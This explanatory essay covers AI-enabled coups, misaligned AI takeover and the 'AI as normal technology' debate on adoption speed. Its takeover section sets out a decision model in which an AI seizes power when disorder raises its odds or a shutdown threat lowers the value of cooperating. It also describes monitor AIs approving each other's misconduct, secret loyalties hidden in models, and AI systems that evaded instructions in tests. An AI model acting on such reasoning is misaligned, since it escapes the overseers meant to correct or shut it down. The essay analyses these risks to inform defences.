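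Researchers have already trained models that hide their objectives, but Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a major AI product, because it would take a lot of technical work and the deception would be easy to discover. They cite an experiment in which auditors with access to a model's training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Inspectors therefore need to see how a company builds its models as well as the finished product.

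The third feature is exclusive access to the most capable systems. To show how large an advantage this could be, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the biggest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million

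to

10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

Estimates of the number of AI workers, each matching a human expert, vary enormously because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Even a million would be a much larger staff of strategists, lawyers, programmers and engineers than any past plotter had.

Safety precautions could limit who can use these AI workers. If a model is good at hacking, a company might reasonably withhold it from the public, and then from most of its own employees. The chief executive could still demand unrestricted use, and a president could do the same on grounds of national security. If AI took over the company's research, fewer employees would need access. People trying to stop a coup would then have weaker AI than the people attempting it.

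A group with such an advantage might hack an army's machines, especially if one developer's AI had designed most of them and they shared the same flaws. It might build its own drones in automated factories. Less futuristically, it might take over the AI adviser that most officers rely on. In the report's example, the adviser tells them all at once that the coup has wide military support and has already succeeded. Plotters in Ghana had to capture a radio station to create that impression.

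Small forces have seized power before. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson suggests that a coup might succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing. Most of the Petrograd garrison did nothing in October 1917, and that let the Bolsheviks take the city. So designing military AI to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, which might seem safest, could also help a coup succeed.

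### Presidents and prime ministers

A head of government already has lawful authority over the army and can act openly. Davidson told AXRP that he was not confident US law would forbid a robot army that obeyed the president, although he thought such an army would go against the Constitution's intent. A president could therefore argue for one in public and defeat objectors one at a time.

This would not require much disorder. A serious scare could be enough, because disorder is mainly useful for stopping people from checking what the government is buying. Davidson and colleagues expect war, or the threat of it, to rush AI into the armed forces, and pandemics and natural disasters to give leaders emergency powers to install it elsewhere. Armies' usual slowness to adopt new technology may offer little protection. Hadshar worries that armed forces that adopt AI very slowly and then suddenly speed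 up will have had no practice at vetting it.

The disorder and the seizure of power could be years apart. A president might install obedient AI systems during a war and leave office peacefully, and a successor might use them to cancel an election when the country is calm. The successor's coup would appear to have needed no disorder, even though the earlier disorder had made it possible.

A leader could also create the scare. In another of the report's scenarios, a head of state uses AI to attack his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to cause turmoil that nobody plans, through job losses, rivalry between states, accidents and divisive new questions such as whether AI systems should have rights. The statistical studies they cite provide little evidence about how much turmoil an established democracy could withstand.

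AXRP asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. He said 10 percent, called the number "very made up", and added that it was roughly his figure for a takeover by AI itself. He thought a few of the necessary steps were fairly likely, such as a handful of companies coming to control the most capable AI. Others were less likely, including an executive deciding to do something outrageous and the technical plan working. Two steps with a 40 percent chance each would give

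0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent

which he regarded as close enough to 10. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because either a company or the government might do it.

Davidson's estimate is an informed guess, and it is very high. A democracy with a 0.1 percent risk of a seizure in an ordinary year would take about 105 years to accumulate a 10 percent risk. Davidson gave no end date and did not separate coups that exploit disorder from coups that would succeed without it, so we can't use his estimate to work out how much disorder adds to the risk.

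### Company leaders

Private companies have helped overthrow governments, but these were usually rich foreign firms in poor countries, and they relied on local soldiers. Arms manufacturers have not used the fighter planes they build to seize power, partly because they don't employ the pilots. Davidson points out that a company whose weapons needed no pilots would not face this obstacle. Competition between suppliers is another check, which would disappear if one company's AI designed everybody's weapons.

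The main difficulty is keeping a model's hidden loyalty secret. If an outsider kept a copy of the model, somebody might discover the loyalty with a new test five years later. The armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and the loyalty would have to reach enough of them without alerting any of the contractors or military reviewers, who already look for foreign sabotage. Davidson thinks all this might be impossible.

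Disorder would both help and hurt a company executive trying to seize power. It would make officials less careful about what they buy, and it might leave officers confused enough to believe a false report from an AI adviser. But a crisis also brings investigators, and presidents in a crisis like to take control of important companies. A patient executive might do better with years of routine government purchasing, followed by a short period of confusion.

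Hadshar thinks people can lose control of their government without a coup. Her account combines open power grabs with two slower processes, the concentration of wealth and a decline in people's ability to understand what is happening. In a scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the technology companies. Most voters have no job, so they choose whoever promises the most generous payments. A handful of very rich people decide foreign policy and investment.

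Nobody in this story has to break the accepted rules, so it may never become a seizure of power, but it shows how standing power could grow until a seizure was easy or unnecessary. The disorder is mainly confusion, because change may be too fast to follow, companies may hide what their systems can do, and AI advisers may subtly favour the companies that made them. In a fictional example from the 80,000 Hours profile, a president tries to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models produced by one company's AI predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the president's proposal fails. The government functions throughout, but officials can no longer get independent advice.

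Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, doubted that AI would mislead people so badly. She cited research finding that most people still get their news from established sources and are hard to fool. Hadshar agreed that things might turn out fine, since AI can also check facts cheaply. She is more concerned about journalists and judges, because they matter more than the average voter as a check on power and may soon have too much material to read without AI. Keeping several independent AI systems in newsrooms and courts would be a fairly cheap precaution against AI misleading them.

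Hadshar and Davidson both think wealth and confusion matter too, but Hadshar gives them more weight. She also thinks a company could build a secret robot army only after a very large jump in AI capability, whereas a head of state could install loyal systems even if progress were slower and several companies were selling similar products.

### AI systems that act for themselves

A plotter who trusts a misaligned AI system may end up serving its goals. Davidson told AXRP that a president might stage a successful coup with AI systems that only seemed loyal, and then lose power to them. AI systems can already break into some well-defended computer networks, and some have cheated or evaded instructions in tests, but this falls far short of taking over a country.

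Carlsmith treats an AI system's decision to seize power as a comparison between its best unauthorised plan and its best alternative. The comparison matters only if the system can make and carry out plans, cares about results in the world, and cares about them far enough into the future for a seizure to be worthwhile. As in the calculation for human coup plotters, let *p* be the chance of success, and *B* and *C* the values of success and failure. Let *M* be the system's reluctance to do what the plan requires, such as lying, and *A* the value of carrying on as before. A rational system would act if

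*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C* − *M* > *A*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *B* is 100, *C* is 0, *M* is 5 and *A* is 60. If the plan has a 30 percent chance of success in a calm year, it is worth 25 to the system, much less than 60, so the system keeps working normally. If disorder raises the chance to 70 percent, the plan is worth 65 and the system acts. But disorder may also damage what the system wanted to control, and Carlsmith notes that a ruined world may be less attractive to take over. If *B* falls to 80, the plan is worth only 51 even with a 70 percent chance of success, and the system again does better by working normally.

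People can make a takeover less likely without making it impossible, for instance by making AI systems more averse to deception or ordinary cooperation more rewarding. These measures would do less to restrain a system with a decisive strategic advantage, because its attempt would be unlikely to fail.

Carlsmith distinguishes several forms of this advantage by how many AI systems a takeover would need and whether they would have to work together.

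In a unilateral takeover, one AI system could defeat everybody else by itself, so disorder would add little. Carlsmith considers such a takeover disturbingly plausible if AI research suddenly speeds up, but not inevitable. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist by then, and people could have used them to improve computer security and to monitor the new system.

In a coordinated takeover, no single AI system is strong enough to win alone, but several could win together. For example, a system assigned to monitor another might deliberately approve its misconduct. The systems would need a way to cooperate and a reason to side with one another rather than with people. If their goals differed, each would get only a share of the gains, and a reliable agreement with people might serve it better. Disorder could help the systems by overloading the staff who monitor their communications, but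 it could also cut the connections between them.

Uncoordinated takeovers probably depend most on disorder. In these, AI systems in different places seize resources separately, and people lose control because they can't deal with them all. People have time to recover between incidents that are months apart, but may not if they all happen in the same week. Unconnected systems would normally be unlikely to act so close together, but a war or a huge power failure could make this much more likely by improving many systems' chances of success at once. One system's visible success might then encourage others, just as soldiers join a coup that seems to be winning.

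Carlsmith's broader concept is a "global vulnerability condition", in which people would have a real chance of permanently losing control if they stopped taking precautions and AI systems sought power. They remain in charge only because their precautions work, the AI systems don't try to take power, or both. Carlsmith expects this condition to be much harder to avoid than a single all-powerful AI. People will probably use some AI systems to guard against others, and they would be in serious trouble if the guards changed sides or stopped working.

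Disorder could matter most for AI systems by interrupting the precautions against them. People have to install security updates, read the monitoring reports and decide whether to shut a system down. If a war or a collapsing government takes them away from that work, a country that was relying on those precautions has to rely on the AI systems' goals instead. This could happen without any system becoming more capable. The disorder would not have to be extreme, since a few weeks without competent supervision might be enough.

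All this assumes that many systems are misaligned in ways that lead them to seek power. If only one is, the others may help stop it. But copies of the same model are likely to share the same faults, so having many AI systems protects a government less if they all use the same model.

### Would disorder still matter if AI replaced people?

Four attempts to seize power show how the power someone already holds can combine with disorder. In one of them, in 1970, the Japanese novelist Yukio Mishima and four followers took a general hostage at a military base in Tokyo. Mishima gave a speech from a balcony urging the soldiers to rise up and restore the emperor's power. They jeered at him, and he went back inside and killed himself.

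| | Calm | Disorder |
|---|---|---|
| **Low standing power** | Mishima in Japan, 1970: failed. A modern equivalent is a few extremists with a public AI model. | Pizarro in Peru, 1532: succeeded. A modern equivalent is a misaligned AI system with little access during a war. |
| **High standing power** | Yoon in South Korea, 2024: failed. A modern equivalent is a president with a partly automated army in an ordinary year. | Hitler as chancellor of Germany, 1933: succeeded. A modern equivalent is a president with the same army after a major attack. |

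Both attempts made during disorder succeeded and both made in calm failed, but these four cases only illustrate the combinations and can't prove a rule. Kapp failed despite serious disorder and the support of part of an army. South Korea was also less calm politically than economically, because Yoon was in a bitter dispute with the legislature.

The table helps to test a serious objection to the argument about openings. If AI can replace soldiers and officials, a leader may be able to seize power in any year, so disorder hardly matters. If it can't, disorder matters just as it did before, and AI adds nothing except perhaps more disorder. Yoon's case illustrates the first half of the objection. Many of his soldiers were reluctant to stop legislators from entering the National Assembly, but machines that obeyed only Yoon could have kept them out regardless of how much disorder there was in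 the country.

However, AI will probably replace some of these people well before it can replace them all. Suppose that a plot needs ten key people, such as commanders, police chiefs and senior officials, and fails if any of them refuses to go along with it. Each has an 80 percent chance of going along in calm and a 90 percent chance in disorder. If AI replaces all but *k* of them, the plot's chance of success is 0.8ᵏ in calm and 0.9ᵏ in disorder.

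| People AI has replaced | Success in calm | Success in disorder | Added by disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 11% | 35% | 24 points |
| 5 of 10 | 33% | 59% | 26 points |
| 8 of 10 | 64% | 81% | 17 points |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

In this example, the objection is correct only when nobody is left to refuse. With half the people gone, disorder adds slightly more to the chance of success than it did at the start. The last row also overstates the plotter's position, because machines can break down and opponents may have AI of their own.

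These probabilities are too high for an established democracy. If each of the ten people had a 50 percent chance of going along in calm and 60 percent in disorder, the plot's chance of success would be about 0.1 percent in calm and 0.6 percent in disorder. Replacing eight of them with people certain to go along would raise the chance in calm to 25 percent. So where officials are likely to refuse, replacing them increases the danger much more than frightening them does.

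The calculation also doesn't account for officials watching one another to decide what to do, as soldiers do in a coup. So while people still hold the key posts, disorder could have a larger effect than calculated.

Standing power also changes as a country moves from calm to disorder. A government that rushes AI into its army during a crisis gives more standing power to whoever controls the AI, and that person may keep it after the crisis ends. This answers the objection better than any calculation, because it means that disorder can help produce an automated army that later makes it possible to seize power without disorder.

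### When disorder gets in the way

Some kinds of disorder would make a seizure harder. Advanced AI needs a lot of electricity. Data centres have backup generators, but usually only enough fuel for a day or two, and lorry drivers have to deliver more. The strike of 1920 cut off Berlin's electricity, but Kapp's soldiers could still march without it. An automated regime would be more vulnerable, because a similar strike could shut down the machines serving as its officials and perhaps its army. It would be safe from such a strike only after machines could also run the power stations, repair the cables and deliver the fuel.

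A shortage of chips would take longer to have an effect, because existing chips would keep working. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there would stop many companies and governments from expanding their AI workforces. The shortage would hurt a plotter who still needed to build an advantage, but it might help one who already had an advantage, since rivals would find it harder to catch up.

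Broken networks would affect armed forces within minutes. A human unit that loses contact with headquarters can carry on with its last orders, or decide that they were illegal. A drone that depends on a distant data centre may stop working. Engineers can install the AI on the drone itself, but a small onboard computer usually can't run the most capable models.

These failures would weaken a president less than a company or a misaligned AI system. The president would still have human soldiers, legal authority and an emergency broadcasting system. The company would lose the main thing it had to offer, and the AI system could lose all ability to act, since it needs working computers. Physical breakdown therefore tends to favour people already in office, whereas confusion while infrastructure still works could help any of the three.

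Severe disorder can also leave less power to seize, as the Spanish found with the divided Maya. If a national government has lost control of its provinces, a usurper who takes the capital may gain little power.

Fear of AI may hinder a seizure of power as much as physical damage would. The 80,000 Hours profile suggests that if people think AI is misaligned, they will use less of it, and would-be dictators will be more reluctant to stage a coup with it in case it turns on them. Even one frightening incident could lead governments to take AI out of weapons and ministries, which would remove some of the AI that a later seizure would rely on.

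Withdrawing AI systems can also be dangerous. A ministry that has dismissed its human staff can't easily switch off the systems that replaced them. A misaligned system might also have less to lose if people were about to shut it down. In the earlier example, the system did better to cooperate, which was worth 60, than to try a plan worth 51. If the threat of shutdown cut the value of cooperation to 40, the system would do better to try the plan. People would be safer withdrawing a system's access before it could use that access to resist.

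People guarding against a coup can also watch the wrong group. The profile warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make a company coup harder but a government coup easier. For example, after an AI disaster, voters might demand that the state take over the laboratories, which would bring all the risks of a centralised project.

Some precautions work against all three kinds of usurper. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, and that no one person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's system could operate a robot while another company's system could shut it down. A secret loyalty in one system would then not be enough, unless the same person had corrupted both.

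A determined president might remove such safeguards, but Davidson and colleagues think that many people who would seize power are opportunists, who might never seriously plan to do so unless they had an easy chance. If that is right, safeguards that an expert plotter could eventually defeat would still prevent many attempts, as long as governments did not suspend the safeguards at the first emergency.

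## Will AI spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt?

Buying AI from several developers, or requiring two people to approve each change to a military model, takes years of contracts, testing and legislation. Gradualists think governments will have those years. Their best-known work is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to redefine most jobs over decades.

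### Four stages and what slows each one

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed economy into four stages. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on their paper, lists an example of each stage, a measure for it, and what slows it down.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
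| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Turning a capable model into a reliable tool |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

A model that can pass the bar exam is not yet a useful product for a law firm, because lawyers' work is mostly not answering exam questions. It also has to be reliable, which is different from being accurate on average. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time. If it always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, a firm can give it those tasks and have people do the rest. If it fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time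 on every task, someone has to check all its work. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Some products can improve only after people start using them. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers need to learn from failures on real roads, while many people don't want to be the test subjects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in its lab. Gradualists think progress depends on feedback between research and everyday use, so nobody could do most of the work in secret.

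Adaptation is the slowest stage, and Narayanan said in July 2026 that it had not really begun, even in software engineering. It often requires many organisations to change together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

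### How factories switched to electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. At the time, most large factories ran on steam. One big engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts from the shaft drove the machines below. Owners had to put machines where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

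Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts, which gained them little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build cheaper single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the others. They also had to train workers differently and write off usable buildings.

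According to Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, around half in 1919, and more than three quarters in 1929. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David linked new factory designs to a surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, four decades after Edison's power station opened. Narayanan also puts the delay at 40 years, and Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* puts it at about 50.

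Electrification is good evidence that a plainly better technology can take decades to pay off, but weaker evidence about how long AI will take. Electricity needed power lines, motors and new buildings, while people can use AI on computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company can now give a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost instantly, but they think this speeds up adoption only slightly, because people and organisations still have to change how they work. AI may help them make those changes, which electric motors could not do. For example, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's old databases.

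The economist Paul Krugman thinks other episodes deserve as much weight as electrification. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. The link between an invention and its economic effects is too loose to predict the pace of AI's effects from one case.

### How slow change could close openings

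Gradual change would help workers and governments. Suppose an occupation of 100,000 people will lose half its jobs, and 3 percent of its workers retire or leave each year. If the loss takes 25 years, employment falls by about 2.7 percent a year, so employers need not dismiss anyone. If it takes five years, employment falls by about 13 percent a year, and employers have to dismiss roughly 10,000 people in the first year alone.

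When an occupation declines slowly, young people still suffer because almost nobody is hired into it, but they have time to train for something else. There is also no sudden wave of mass dismissals that a leader could use to justify emergency rule.

Slower adoption also helps public finances. Under the invented tax rates used earlier, a fall in labour's share of income from 60 to 50 percent reduces tax revenue, and the economy would have to be about 7 percent larger to make up the loss. That requires an extra third of a percentage point of growth a year if the change takes 20 years, but about three and a half points a year if it takes two. Few rich countries could manage the faster rate, so the government would have to raise taxes or borrow quickly.

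Legislatures would also have time to adapt. While American factories were switching to electricity, most states passed laws to compensate injured workers, and a constitutional amendment in 1913 allowed a federal income tax. Gradual diffusion might also make the race to build AI less intense. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in May 2025 that if AI takes decades to affect the economy, a country gains little by being a few months ahead. A government that believed this would have less reason to rush AI into its army or attack a rival's data centres.

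Finally, slow adoption lets people learn from small failures. Narayanan says that many companies that hastily automated their work with agents are discovering problems, such as an agent deleting data the business depends on. Other companies can then keep better backups. But people can learn from small failures only if they notice them and the failures come before the large ones. An AI system with a secret loyalty might work perfectly for years, until the person it served ordered it to act. Gradual adoption would give inspectors more time to find the loyalty, but would not expose it on its own.

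Change that is slow for a whole economy can still be fast for one trade. The IMF (2025) describes how power looms took over the work of handloom weavers during the first industrial revolution. The weavers had few other jobs to go to and barely survived, working 18-hour days as their wages collapsed. A longer transition also does not necessarily carry less total risk, because risk accumulates over the extra years.

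Whatever slows the adoption of AI may also slow the public response to it. A government that can't modernise air traffic control in half a century may take just as long to decide who can give orders to a military AI system. Institutions can adapt in time only if they change faster than AI spreads, and we can't tell from the slowness of firms whether legislatures are quicker.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

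Several of Kapoor and Narayanan's statements about what AI can do are now out of date. In May 2025 they wrote that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, and that general-purpose agents could not operate independently where mistakes had serious consequences. A year later, they and three colleagues acknowledged growing evidence that agents could work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

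In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere near the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect apparently unrelated ideas, with a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These are creative achievements by any ordinary standard, though they also fit Narayanan's claim that AI does best where somebody can check the answer.

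They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters led the best AI systems by about 20 points a question in a comparison run by the forecasting site Metaculus. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In September, AI systems took the top two places in a Metaculus contest open to both people and machines. A tie does not refute the prediction, but the trend gives little reason to expect it to hold for long.

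Narayanan and Kapoor have also tested whether AI can do research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) draws on an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering unaided but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Two months later, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* found a newer model more efficient than human experts at choosing experiments on a different set of open-ended tasks.

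Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of this bears on their main claim. They predict slow effects because adoption is slow, not because capability will stop improving, so a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. This is consistent, but it means that AI test scores can't confirm or refute their view. The exception is an intelligence explosion, since they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong about nearly everything.

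In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their paper, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make the most important qualification to their argument that AI will spread slowly: an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion therefore delays job losses but not cyberattacks. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience against attackers, meaning many separate defences across society, so that no single failure is disastrous.

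Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, he agrees the labour market will change slowly, but thinks the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" government action. They describe three signs of such action: it restricts something before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders.

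Bypassing lawmakers in this way has also repeatedly created an opening for seizures of power. They warn that governments must either invest heavily in resilience or resort to extraordinary measures later, and they think the US federal government's slowness makes such measures tempting. If they are right, AI could spread slowly through the economy and still lead to emergency rule, because a government that had neglected its defences for years might have no milder way to respond to an attack.

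### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Company surveys support the gradualists. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent said their firms used AI, but around nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

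The US Census Bureau's survey found much lower adoption, roughly 18 percent of businesses in early 2026. It counts a corner shop the same as a bank and asks only about the previous two weeks. Neither survey shows how much of a firm's work AI does. A company counts as a user whether one accountant sometimes uses a chatbot or the accounts department has been automated.

Narayanan's slides give a better measure, though an old one. About 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. His figures imply that AI makes each of those hours about 25 percent more productive, so the gain for the whole economy would be between

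0.5% × 0.25 ≈ 0.13%

and

3.5% × 0.25 ≈ 0.88%

Such a small gain, spread over two or three years, would be almost impossible to detect in national statistics. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years, so there has been no productivity explosion so far. But if AI assisted with 20 percent of working hours, the same calculation would give a gain of 5 percent, and several years of that growth could arrive before economists agreed on the cause.

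The number of AI users has grown faster than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested it would. In their 2025 guide, they argued that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months mostly because people were curious, and that it took another year to reach 200 million. But ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users when the guide came out, and more than a billion people now use AI. The guide's figures on how intensively people use AI are more persuasive. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on a given day.

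AI companies are far ahead of everyone else in using AI. It writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. Narayanan treats software engineering as an early sign of what other professions can expect, and finds it reassuring. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result, and he thinks AI has not reduced that work. Every company he and Kapoor examined that blamed layoffs on AI was also under financial pressure. But employment in computer programming seems to have fallen in France and the United States while output rose, so the reassurance may not last.

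The average rate of AI adoption is a poor guide to the danger of a seizure of power, because that danger depends on a few organisations. An army could hand its logistics to a single AI supplier while a typical firm still runs its payroll on a spreadsheet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect professional codes, liability and regulation to prevent reckless adoption in risky fields, and their case is convincing for medicine. In a 2024 survey, 12 percent of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

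An army in a crisis faces weaker limits on how fast it can adopt AI, because its leaders can waive their own rules and, unlike hospitals, don't face lawsuits from patients. In their May 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that they had not analysed military AI. For this debate, that omission is the largest gap in their argument, because the people who command armed force also have the strongest motive to adopt AI quickly.

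### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 AI helped create a sudden danger to a large part of the internet, which tested how quickly institutions could respond. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Two flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a website's server without a password.

According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), several worrying bugs had been in PHP for more than ten years. Researchers found them in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so PHP's developers left them alone. Earlier in 2026 a security team called Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Leaving the bugs alone was reasonable in 2024 but became dangerous within two years because finding a way to attack had become easier.

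News of the PHP2Shell vulnerability leaked before the patches were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches were released. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the release.

On 21 October PHP's developers released corrected versions of the four most recent editions. CircleID's *PHP Releases Emergency Security Patches as Researchers Report Exploit Attempts* reports that authorities urged everyone to update at once. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes how system administrators around the world began installing the fixes.

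Operators had trouble applying the emergency PHP fixes. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day trying to find out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. *PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that mass attacks began soon after the release, that many servers were running outdated versions, and that some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them. Five days later, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further serious flaw that would not get an emergency fix.

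The known harm was small. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. On 30 October Whittaker wrote that the wave of website hacks had been "largely averted". Some intruders may have gone unnoticed, since a careful spy would hide the break-in.

This supports the gradualists' idea of resilience. A small foundation, website owners and security companies dealt with most of the danger within days, without a new law or an emergency decree. AI helped the defenders first because the team that found the attack reported it instead of selling it.

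But the same events could have gone much worse with a little bad luck. If criminals had worked out the attack first, the early attempts might have lasted months instead of four days. Few people fix such flaws, and this time they had only one emergency to deal with. Three at once, during a war or a disputed election, would have been harder to handle.

The response to such an emergency might itself help a plotter, because people use a national broadcaster's website to check whether a rumour is true. If the BBC had to restrict its site on the night somebody circulated a fake announcement that the government had resigned, soldiers and officials would have one less way to learn that it was false. Nobody was attempting this in October 2026, and no ministry or court is known to have stopped working.

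### If machines can do the thinking

Past technologies may be a poor guide to AI because none of them could do general intellectual work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. If machines take over mental work as well, it is unclear what people would move to. The post suggests that "normal" is the wrong word for a technology that could eventually replace people in most of what they do.

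Narayanan expects people to move from doing intellectual work to directing and judging it, much as a crane operator directs a load instead of lifting it. He points out that demand can grow when a task becomes cheaper. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the number of radiologists has since grown.

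These examples may only describe the early part of a longer process. A new machine can raise demand for the old kind of worker until another machine takes over the remaining tasks. The number of bank tellers in the United States has fallen by more than a third since the late 2000s, as customers moved to online and phone banking. Roots of Progress gives the older example of railways, which at first increased the demand for horses because horses carried goods between the station and the farm. The US agricultural census of 1860 remarked on the "extraordinary increase in the number of horses", but horses lost that work too once lorries and tractors could do it.

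Unlike horses, people can vote, own property and learn new trades. They also control the legal barriers to automation. Narayanan notes that a new medicine needs clinical trials lasting 10 to 15 years, however clever its inventor, and that many regulations forbid today's AI from doing certain work. Such barriers would slow even a system that could think as well as any person, but a frightened or ambitious government could quickly remove them.

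Some critics accept Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable but reject their conclusion. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the two are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but that a more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The timing still matters a great deal for a seizure of power, because if AI can't replace most workers until the 2040s, governments have two decades to decide how far soldiers, police and election officials should be replaceable.

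### Losing influence slowly

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that gradual change could be dangerous even if it never causes a crisis. If institutions serve people largely because they depend on people, AI could end that dependence while leaving elections and courts formally unchanged. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to use their influence in another to win it back.

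Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the idea that people lose political influence when they stop being economically useful. Most no longer work, yet they are among the most powerful groups of voters in rich democracies, and governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. But pensioners live in societies where most of their children work and where soldiers and police officers expect to retire one day. No country has tried to protect the rights of a whole population whose work and military service it did not need.

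Narayanan shares more of this worry than the word "normal" suggests. In a July talk, he said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI had no harmful goals. He also described a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and then lose what skill they had. The same could happen in a ministry. After ten years of relying on AI to draft its rules and check its accounts, it might have nobody left who could tell whether the work was honest.

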